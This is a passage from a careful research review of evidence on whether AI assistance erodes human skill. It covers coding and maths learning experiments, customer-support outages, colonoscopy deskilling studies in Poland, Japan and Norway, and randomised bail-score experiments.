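*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises three other experiments, by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), that were more like an examiner's daily work and had a less encouraging result. People judged the nutrients in meals, and they learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. But when they decided first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than they did from only being told whether they were right. Perhaps the recommendation let them compare answers and move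 on without reading the explanation.

What the software shows after the reviewer's first answer may matter as much as having the reviewer answer first. If the examiner enters "pay" and the model disagrees, the software could first show her the two photographs that don't fit the driver's statement, and reveal the model's answer, "refer", only after she has reconsidered. Trattner also cites research in which explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved people's later decisions without AI.

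### AI help from the start

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the Anthropic trial mentioned earlier, in which developers with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz and those without one scored 67%. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to all of them. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

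InfoQ reports that developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as those who had no AI, while developers who had it generate their code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been keener to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* calls the contrast descriptive for this reason. The assisted group also had only about 26 people, so each pattern is based on a handful of developers.

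*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on easier material. The researchers paid Americans a flat fee to solve fraction problems or answer questions about a text. About half could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?" Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

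| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI, after AI help | Solved, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where people who were bad at fractions could have GPT-5 solve the problems. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar that later disappeared, in case the sudden change of screen had hurt the AI users' performance. The gap shrank to six points but remained statistically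 significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

In all three experiments, extra skipping could account for about half of the gap in problems solved, if the people who skipped would otherwise have answered correctly. That part of the gap would reflect willingness to try, not ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a few instant answers, solving a problem alone feels slower and harder than before. An examiner used to instant recommendations might likewise give up sooner on a difficult file during an outage, even if she still knew how to judge it.

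In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group how they had used the help. The 61% who mainly took answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%. Ignoring an AI can't teach anyone more than not having one, so these people must have been more able or more motivated than the average member of the control group, although the easy pretest hadn't shown a significant difference between the groups. The same self-selection could explain why the hint-takers did better than the answer-takers.

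*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly varying the cost of requesting AI help with logic puzzles. From the phase before AI to the phase after it, participants' reward rate rose by 1.95 with no AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. We would expect this order if people learn by solving puzzles themselves, but even the largest difference, between no AI and cheap AI, was only weakly significant.

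### A chatbot that gives hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a more restrictive design on a larger scale, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, was designed to give students hints instead of the answer. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

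The abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reprinted on downes.ca, reports that students did 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When they later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but students who used it did not improve as much working alone as they had in practice.

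Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the tools, so the better result with GPT Tutor is stronger evidence than the comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, and nobody had to commit to an answer before getting help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that such experiments randomise the interface, not how students think. Hints could plausibly work by making students do more of the thinking, but the experiments don't directly establish this.

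Software that won't respond until a person has done some work enforces a first attempt more firmly than an instruction telling the AI to hold back. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes software for a university mathematics course that comments on a student's proof only after the student has written one. It doesn't allow open-ended chat, which makes it harder to extract a solution. The paper also describes a chatbot that was supposed to guide students step by step, but one student got round the guidance by asking directly for the solution.

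Trying again after receiving help may also be useful. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes an experiment with fractions in which some students who made a mistake had to answer three questions in a row correctly on the same skill. Students who had both this requirement and an AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later than students with conventional software. The difference is small, but a result after a week is more relevant to lasting skill than one from a test a minute after practice.

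### When the AI went down in customer support

Evidence from a workplace suggests the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a business-software company. An AI system based on GPT suggested replies as customers typed, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the system mainly in late 2020 and early 2021.

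When the AI system failed, for minutes or hours at a time, agents worked faster than they had before they got it. If they had come to depend on it, they should have been slower. Compared with the period before the AI, chats were roughly 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during large outages, although the outage estimates are noisy. In outages one month after they got the AI, agents were hardly faster than before, but after three months they were clearly faster.

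The agents who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month with the AI improved most. Those who often departed from them were no faster during outages than before they got the AI, even after months of access. This counts against the idea that people must produce their own answers to become good at a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted. The AI firm that built the system had trained it to favour the style of the support company's best agents, so newcomers who used its suggestions practised good replies, and they saw within moments whether those replies worked. An examiner who is shown only "pay" or "refer" can't learn in that way.

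There are other reasons the outage result doesn't prove that AI-first work is safe for skills. It measures how long chats took, not how well agents solved the problem, because the researchers had no data on resolution for individual chats. Outages were rare and not random, so the chats during them may have differed from usual ones. Agents also chose for themselves how closely to follow the AI. Even when working normally, the system gave no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so agents had regular, unplanned practice without it, far more than a 5% quota would provide.

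### Why a person might remember what she checked

Trattner tries to explain when AI help leaves people with a skill. His preprint, dated October 2026 and not yet peer reviewed, contains a mathematical model and simulations but no data from people. The model describes people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim and, after each judgement, get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI.

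What matters in the theory is whether the person makes a check, meaning a genuine attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise, and the only trial tested athletes. A person who asks whether the trial studied the right people has made a check, even if she then reaches the wrong conclusion. A person who copies the AI's correct verdict has not. In slightly simplified notation, the strength of a rule in memory is

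strength = ln(*b* + Σ *w* · *t*^(−*d*))

Here *b* represents what the person knew before practice, *t* is the time since each practice case, and *d* sets how fast the effect of a case fades. The weight *w* is 1 if the person made a check and a small fraction if they only read the explanation. If *d* is 0.5, a check made four days ago adds 0.5 to the sum, and one made 100 days ago adds 0.1. If reading without checking has a weight of 0.1, ten such cases add as much as one check made at the same time. In the full model, *d* is higher when the rule is already fresh in memory, so the effect of checks spread over several weeks lasts longer than that of the same number made in one sitting.

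People check less when they believe that the AI is reliable. Trattner simulated 24 practice cases over three weekly sessions, followed by an unaided test 90 days later:

| Practice with | Cases checked | Gain in later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that is always right | 16% | (baseline) |
| An AI that people believe makes mistakes, but doesn't | 40% | 2.4 points |
| An AI that does make mistakes | 57% | 3.6 points |
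| An AI that is always right, and a task that requires a check | 100% | 5.8 points |

The figures follow from the model's assumptions and, as Trattner stresses, are not evidence that people learn this way. If people learn nearly as much from reading an explanation as from making a check, the gains almost disappear. He thinks this is most likely for novices, who learn well from worked examples.

If the theory is right, seeing the AI's answer first would harm reviewers' skills more as the AI improves, because they would have less reason to check. Answering before the AI would help because reviewers can't copy a recommendation they haven't seen, though they could still guess instead of checking.

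Trattner's simulated task suggests another way to get the examiner to think, even if she has seen the recommendation. The software could show "refer" and ask which of four changes to the file would turn the decision into "pay", which she couldn't answer by copying the recommendation. Answering would take longer than clicking a button, and someone would have to write good questions, so an insurer might use this on a few claims a day. Nobody has yet tested whether it would keep her skilled.

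### Learning a skill and keeping one

Most people in these experiments were learning a skill, not trying to keep one. Greengrass expects experienced people to recover a lost skill faster than beginners can learn it, so answering before seeing the AI's help might benefit experienced people even when the feedback is poor.

A veteran's skill rests on thousands of cases and probably fades much more slowly than anything a person learns in an afternoon. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments had learned fractions years earlier and would not have forgotten them in 15 minutes. The AI users missed a warm-up that the control group got, and perhaps lost some patience. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and don't know whether the effect would have lasted hours or days. It might vanish overnight or build up, so multiplying it by years of AI use would be a mistake.

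Longer studies and studies of professionals are rare. Trattner describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2026) in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. The consultants were professionals, but not in data science. He also cites a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people's unaided accuracy at judging claims fell over four weeks of dialogues with an AI. That study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

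Agents with more than a year's experience were no more productive overall with the customer-support AI, and the quality of their work fell slightly while they used it. Yet the rate at which they followed its suggestions rose faster than newcomers' did, until both groups followed them about equally often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the best agents may stop making the effort to write an excellent reply when the AI offers an adequate one. Their outage analysis grouped agents by how closely they followed the AI, not by experience, so the faster chats during outages could have come mostly from newer agents who were still learning, while experienced agents' unaided skill stayed the same or declined.

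An insurer has fairly good grounds to require a new examiner to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, especially during training on closed claims whose correct outcome it knows. After she answers, it could show her that outcome with an explanation, much as Kumar and colleagues did. For an examiner with 15 years' experience, the argument for answering first rests on theory and on the fall in unaided detection among experienced endoscopists, who had not been making their own judgments before seeing the AI's. No experiment has shown that several years of answering first would leave her better at judging claims alone than several years of seeing the recommendation from the start.

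## Colonoscopy clinics that worked partly with and partly without AI

Some colonoscopy clinics have done a large share of their examinations without AI, as a by-product of how they introduced it. Four clinics in Poland and a hospital in Japan used AI for only about half of the examinations that researchers analysed, so their doctors kept working without it far more often than a 5% quota would require. When working without AI, the doctors in Poland found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, while in Japan the share held steady. A third study, in Norway, followed doctors who used AI for a time and then stopped.

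### What the AI does during an examination

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The endoscopist looks for growths called polyps, especially precancerous adenomas, and can usually remove them during the procedure. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and they miss very small and flat ones more often.

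Polyp-detection software is a neural network trained on many labelled colonoscopy images and videos. It analyses the live camera picture and marks anything that looks like a polyp, typically with a box on the screen. The doctor then looks more closely and decides what to do. This is concurrent use, because the box appears while the doctor is still searching. Independent-first judgment would mean inspecting the bowel twice, once with the software off and once with it on, which few patients would want. The practical way to give the doctor unaided practice is to leave the software off for a whole examination.

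Patients whose doctors have a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because a high ADR reflects a careful and complete inspection. But ADR is a crude measure, because a patient with one tiny adenoma counts as much as a patient with five large ones.

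AI usually raises the ADR in randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas are very small, and no randomised trial has yet shown that patients end up with fewer cancers. Henry and East worry that AI could weaken the link between ADR and cancer, because a doctor might find more trivial adenomas without inspecting the bowel any better. That objection doesn't apply to the ADR measured without AI, which still depends on how well the doctor looks, so it is a reasonable measure of unaided performance.

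### Poland: half the examinations unaided, and detection still fell

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. The researchers excluded screening examinations and analysed only diagnostic ones, which patients had because of symptoms, earlier polyps or other medical reasons.

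Accounts of the study differ on whether the clinics assigned patients to AI randomly or by day, and both descriptions come from the paper. The AI processor switched itself on for some days and off for others, so the date of the examination determined whether a patient got AI. Budzyń and colleagues call this random assignment but don't explain how the days were chosen. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the clinics had randomised all the unaided patients in the later period.

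This uncertainty matters less than it might seem because the main result compares unaided examinations before and after the introduction of AI, and nobody randomly assigned patients to one period or the other. Random assignment within the later period would only make the patients on AI days comparable with those on AI-free days.

The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The doctors then did 734 examinations with AI and 648 (47%) without. Their unaided ADR was 28.4% before AI (226 of 795 patients) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was entirely due to the doctors, they missed adenomas in about 39 later patients whose adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

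Budzyń and colleagues also estimated an odds ratio for detection, where the odds are the number of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma divided by the number in whom she doesn't. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, they found that the odds were 0.69 times what they had been before AI (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The fall was very uneven:

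| Clinic | Unaided ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The ADR of the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could easily be chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and a result that depends so heavily on five people could have many causes besides AI.

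Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large drops at the best clinics. A clinic with an unusually high ADR in one period has often been a bit lucky and tends to do worse in the next. This could explain why ADR fell more at clinics 1 and 3 than at the others, but not why the average for all four fell, unless the clinics as a group had an unusually good autumn.

In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later in their reply to letters about the study, which they described as a way to generate hypotheses that trials should test.

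### Japan: AI in half the rooms

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same doctors worked in both throughout, so they probably did about the same share of colonoscopies without AI as the Polish doctors, but for three years instead of three months.

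The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar one examined without it, using age, sex, the reason for the examination and how clean the bowel was. This left 4,712 patients, half in each group. The ADR was 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without, according to a conference report on the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

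To see whether unaided performance changed, Okumura and colleagues used cumulative summation, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when she doesn't. The researcher sets the size of the steps so that the score stays level if a doctor performs exactly to standard. If the standard is an ADR of 25%, finding an adenoma could move the score three steps forward, and finding none could move it one step back. The score of a doctor who does better than the standard then drifts steadily forward.

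High detectors, whose ADR was at least 25% before AI, scored better than the standard on their unaided examinations, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. Low detectors showed no significant change.

This is reassuring, but the method isn't very sensitive to the kind of fall the Polish researchers reported. If a doctor starts well above the standard, her curve will drift in the good direction even if she learns nothing. If the standard is 25% and her ADR drops from 40% to 32%, the curve will still drift that way, only more slowly. Each doctor also did few examinations. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53, which means an average of 44 matched unaided examinations each over three years. The curves therefore describe groups of doctors better than individuals. If some weak doctors left the hospital and better ones replaced them,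 unaided detection could hold steady even though the doctors who stayed were getting worse.

The patients in the two kinds of room may have been less similar than the matching suggests. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suspect that AI distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them, and that an unmeasured difference between the patients is a more likely explanation. Such a difference would affect the conclusion about unaided skill only if it changed over the three years.

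The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners. It also contrasts the Japanese finding with a fall in Poland, which it wrongly says was concentrated among less experienced doctors. All the Polish doctors were experienced.

### Norway: AI for a while, then none

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting AI, at least 100 with it and at least 100 after they stopped using it. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The final analysis covered 5,013 examinations done between November 2021 and June 2025.

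Unlike the other two studies, this one had no planned share of colonoscopies without AI during the AI phase. It therefore tests whether doctors can return to unaided work after a period of using AI, not whether regular unaided cases keep them skilled while they use it.

Pedersen and colleagues also used a different outcome measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it excludes the smallest polyps and relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

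| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced doctors' unadjusted detection rate was four points higher than at the start, but the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, was almost exactly one. The doctors who did most of the final-phase examinations had tended to find more polyps from the start.

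The intervals include changes large enough to matter in either direction. They run from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two for the experienced doctors, and from a fall of about five to a rise of nearly seven for the inexperienced doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues count three of the seven as having lost skill, but two of those three are the doctors with 17 and 25 examinations, for whom a couple of polyps more or less would have changed the result.

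On average, the inexperienced doctors did their final-phase examinations about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning over that period could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. This is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, who probably had less left to learn and had a gap of only about ten months.

### How far the results really conflict

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than the labels "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. An odds ratio of 0.8 among experienced doctors would fit inside both intervals, and the gap between the two estimates (0.69 and 0.93) could be due to chance. Some of the gap may also come from what the researchers counted. In Poland, doctors found practically the same number of advanced adenomas, the type of most concern, per examination before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063). If the Polish doctors were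 mostly missing very small adenomas, a measure that starts at five millimetres would have captured few of those misses.

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian papers and the conference report from Japan, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

Several differences between the clinics, including their patients, could still explain why unaided detection fell in one country and not in the others. The later Polish patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences left the odds ratio almost unchanged, but the adjustment was rough. It grouped ages only into under 60 and over 60, and the clinics hadn't recorded why more than a third of the patients were examined.

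Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. If the patients with the most worrying symptoms had already been seen, later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

If the patients had fewer adenomas, detection should also have fallen in the examinations done with AI. The ADR in those examinations was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved when they had no AI at all. In a randomised trial, this AI product had raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms, so with the same patients and equally careful doctors, the ADR with AI should have been about 34%.

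So something seems to have held detection down both on days with AI and on days without it. The cause could have been the patients, or doctors who had become less careful in general. Or the AI may have added little. Zhou reports that her hospital tried a different product for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. There is too little Polish data to tell which of these explanations is right.

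Budzyń and colleagues go further with the same figures, suggesting that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI on other patients and had become worse at working without it. This is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the decline in Poland, which is disputed.

A seasonal effect is even harder to rule out. The "before" examinations took place mostly in autumn and the "after" examinations mostly in winter. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection fell there too during the same winter. The Japanese study covered three whole years, so the time of year is unlikely to have distorted its result.

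A heavier workload might explain the decline in unaided detection, since doctors with longer lists may hurry. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, in periods of roughly equal length. But the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, whom the study didn't count, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Some evidence also suggests that a long list does little harm to unaided detection. In 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, described in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, the unaided ADR was 39.4% for a doctor's first three patients of the day and 40.9% for the fourth to seventh. With AI, it dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because doctors tired of the alerts. But these results concern fatigue within a day, not the effect of several busy months.

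Longer exposure to AI can't explain the pattern. If skill declined steadily with use, the Japanese doctors should have lost the most after three years, and the Polish doctors should have lost very little after about three months. The Polish study may have measured a temporary drop while doctors adjusted to AI. A drop lasting a few months would be hard to see in a three-year study.

The doctors' starting level doesn't explain the difference between the two results either. In Poland, ADR fell most at the clinics where it had been highest before AI, while in Japan the high detectors did better than the standard. Good doctors having more to lose might explain the Polish result, but it doesn't explain why good doctors in Japan lost nothing.

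### Lost skill or less effort

If AI did cause at least part of the fall in Poland, the doctors may have become less able to spot adenomas, or they may have been just as able but looked less carefully when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it.

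The amount of practice the doctors had supports them. Before AI, each doctor did an average of 42 unaided diagnostic examinations in the period studied. Afterwards, each did an average of 34, excluding any among the first 100 examinations at each clinic. The AI examinations were largely added to the unaided ones. The doctors may have lost some unaided practice when screening stopped, but not because of AI. It is hard to see how doctors with 28 years' experience would lose the ability to recognize adenomas in three months while still examining dozens of patients without AI.

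The direct evidence for reduced effort is weaker. The Polish researchers cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022), in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. In both studies, participants had AI or expected to have it. A Polish doctor on an AI-free day knew that AI would not mark anything for her, so she had good reason to search properly. The explanation therefore requires that the habit of searching less carried over from the days with AI.

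A habit could plausibly do that. In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people gave up on more problems just after losing AI help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more charitable version of the same idea, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on the software to watch every frame may attend more to washing the bowel wall and looking behind folds. This is sensible while the software is on, but if she works the same way when it is off, she may not watch the images closely enough.

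Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope, which would have been useful evidence. If doctors had become quicker on AI-free days, reduced effort would be the more likely explanation. An unchanged time, though, wouldn't prove that they were watching as closely as before. A better test would be to tell some of the doctors in advance that a colleague will review the recording of an examination done without AI. If their ADR returned to its old level that same day, they would clearly still have the skill.

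Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur while doctors alternate between AI and unaided work, then fade after the AI is gone. This would reconcile their result with the Polish one. It also fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill, since a doctor can drop a habit without relearning anything. But the experienced Norwegian doctors are a poor test of the idea. Their detection didn't improve with AI, and the researchers suspect that some disliked it or didn't use it well. If they were ignoring the AI's boxes, they had no reliance on it to recover from. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI and were no worse afterwards than before, so their result is more informative, despite the limited data from the final phase.

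It is still unknown how using AI during training affects endoscopists' later performance without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials, concludes that AI helps trainees find more adenomas and identifies this question as the priority for research.

### Whether a large unaided share is enough

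The Polish result is evidence against the idea that a small quota of AI-free cases will protect skilled staff. If AI caused the fall, it did so even though the doctors handled 47% of their cases without AI, nearly ten times the share in a 5% quota. A 5% quota wouldn't have prevented the fall unless smaller quotas work better than larger ones.

The three studies together give no sign that doctors keep their skills better when they do a larger share of colonoscopies without AI. The Polish and Japanese doctors did similar shares without AI but had different results. The Norwegian doctors had no planned share of unaided work during the AI phase and showed no clear loss afterwards. However, the clinics differed in so many other ways that this comparison can't rule out a benefit from unaided work. No study compared doctors with different quotas of unaided work, so it isn't known whether the six-point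 fall in Poland would have been larger if the doctors had used AI every day.

The unaided examinations in Poland might also have been better practice if the doctors had received feedback on them. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on an AI-free day normally doesn't find out, like the claims examiner who approves a fraudulent claim. A clinic could provide this feedback by running the software on the recording afterwards and showing her what it would have marked, but the clinic would then have to decide what to do about patients who had gone home with a polyp.

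If the problem is lack of effort, more unaided cases may not help, because a doctor can do any number of them half-heartedly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, which the Polish clinics in effect already had. Their recommendation to track doctors' results with and without AI separately seems more promising. People tend to try harder when others measure their results, and a doctor who sees her unaided adenoma detection rate falling can do something about it. The clinic would need to wait for enough results, since a few dozen examinations per doctor are far too few to tell a real decline from chance.

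This kind of monitoring requires unaided cases, even if they do nothing to preserve skill. The Polish researchers could detect a fall in the detection rate only because the clinics had kept examining some patients without AI. If the clinics had used AI every day, they would have had only the AI-assisted rate of about 25%, and could not have known how their doctors would do if the system failed.

The number of examinations a clinic should do without AI depends on how much doing so harms patients. In the pooled trials, doctors with AI found adenomas in eight more patients per hundred. At that rate, a clinic that did half of its 1,000 yearly examinations unaided would miss adenomas in about 40 more patients a year, though many would be tiny. With a 5% quota, it would miss them in about four more. The smaller quota is much easier to justify to patients, but the clinic would take ten times as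 long to collect the same number of unaided examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. To test a quota of unaided work, researchers would also have to vary its size, for example by having some clinics do 5% of examinations without AI and others 50%, with a third group that never used AI. They would then have to test all the doctors without AI a year or more later. A clinic has good reason to keep some examinations free of AI to measure its doctors' unaided performance, but until such a trial is done, it has no evidence that any particular share will preserve that performance.

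## Randomly withholding the algorithm in court and child-protection cases

The Polish colonoscopy study was hard to interpret because nobody had randomly assigned patients to the period before AI or the period after it. Two American field experiments assigned real cases at random. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials setting bail saw an algorithm's risk score in only half of their hearings. In a Colorado county, social workers deciding which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate saw a score for some families and not for others. The researchers wanted to evaluate the algorithms, not to keep anyone in practice. But an employer who wants reviewers to judge a quota of cases unaided also has to withhold the AI from some cases, on a smaller scale, so the experiments show how to set up such a quota and what drawbacks it might have.

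### Bail hearings with and without a score

People still in custody after an arrest in Dane County go before an official called a commissioner, usually within a few days. The commissioner can release them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or set cash bail, which they must deposit before leaving. To help commissioners choose, the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula based on age, the current charge and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and has a warning flag for violence. For example, a defendant with another charge pending (one point), a past conviction (one point) and one missed court date in the last two years (two points) scores 4 out of 6 for missing court. Local rules convert the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

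A single hearing can't show whether the PSA helps. In one described by PBS Wisconsin, the commissioner called the decision "a close call" and followed the recommendation of a signature bond. According to the Associated Press (2019), the defendant came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. About two months after that, he missed a morning sentencing hearing and came in the afternoon. Even if everyone agreed on whether that counts as a success, nobody could know what the commissioner would have decided without the score.

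The county therefore ran an experiment with a Harvard research group. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) compare the experiment to a drug trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a printout of the PSA in half of the hearings. According to slides by Imai (2024), the clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the commissioner got the printout if there was an even digit in the number. This isn't truly random, but it works like a lottery if nobody can steer a particular defendant towards an even number. In the other half, neither the commissioner nor the lawyers on either side had the score, so the lawyers couldn't mention it in court.

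The score had a modest influence on decisions. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave a signature bond to 45% with the PSA and 58% without it, according to the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime while their case was pending, against 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, and that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently under a different bail decision.

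### The commissioner alone, with the score, and the score alone

If few defendants behave differently because of the bail decision, their later behaviour can't show whether the score made the decisions more accurate. Checking the decisions directly is also hard, because a defendant who can't pay cash bail stays in jail, and nobody learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how random assignment gets round this problem.

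Because defendants were randomly assigned to the two groups, about the same share of each would commit no new crime if everyone got a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70%. According to the counts on Imai's slides, 52.4% of defendants in the group without the score got a signature bond and committed no new crime. The rest of the 70%, or 17.6% of the group, must then have received cash bail unnecessarily. In the group with the score, 53.1% got a signature bond and committed no new crime, which leaves 16.9% who received cash bail unnecessarily. The difference of 0.7 points would be the same whatever the true share is.

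The opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, happened in 22.4% of cases without the score and 21.3% with it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the score didn't significantly improve the decisions.

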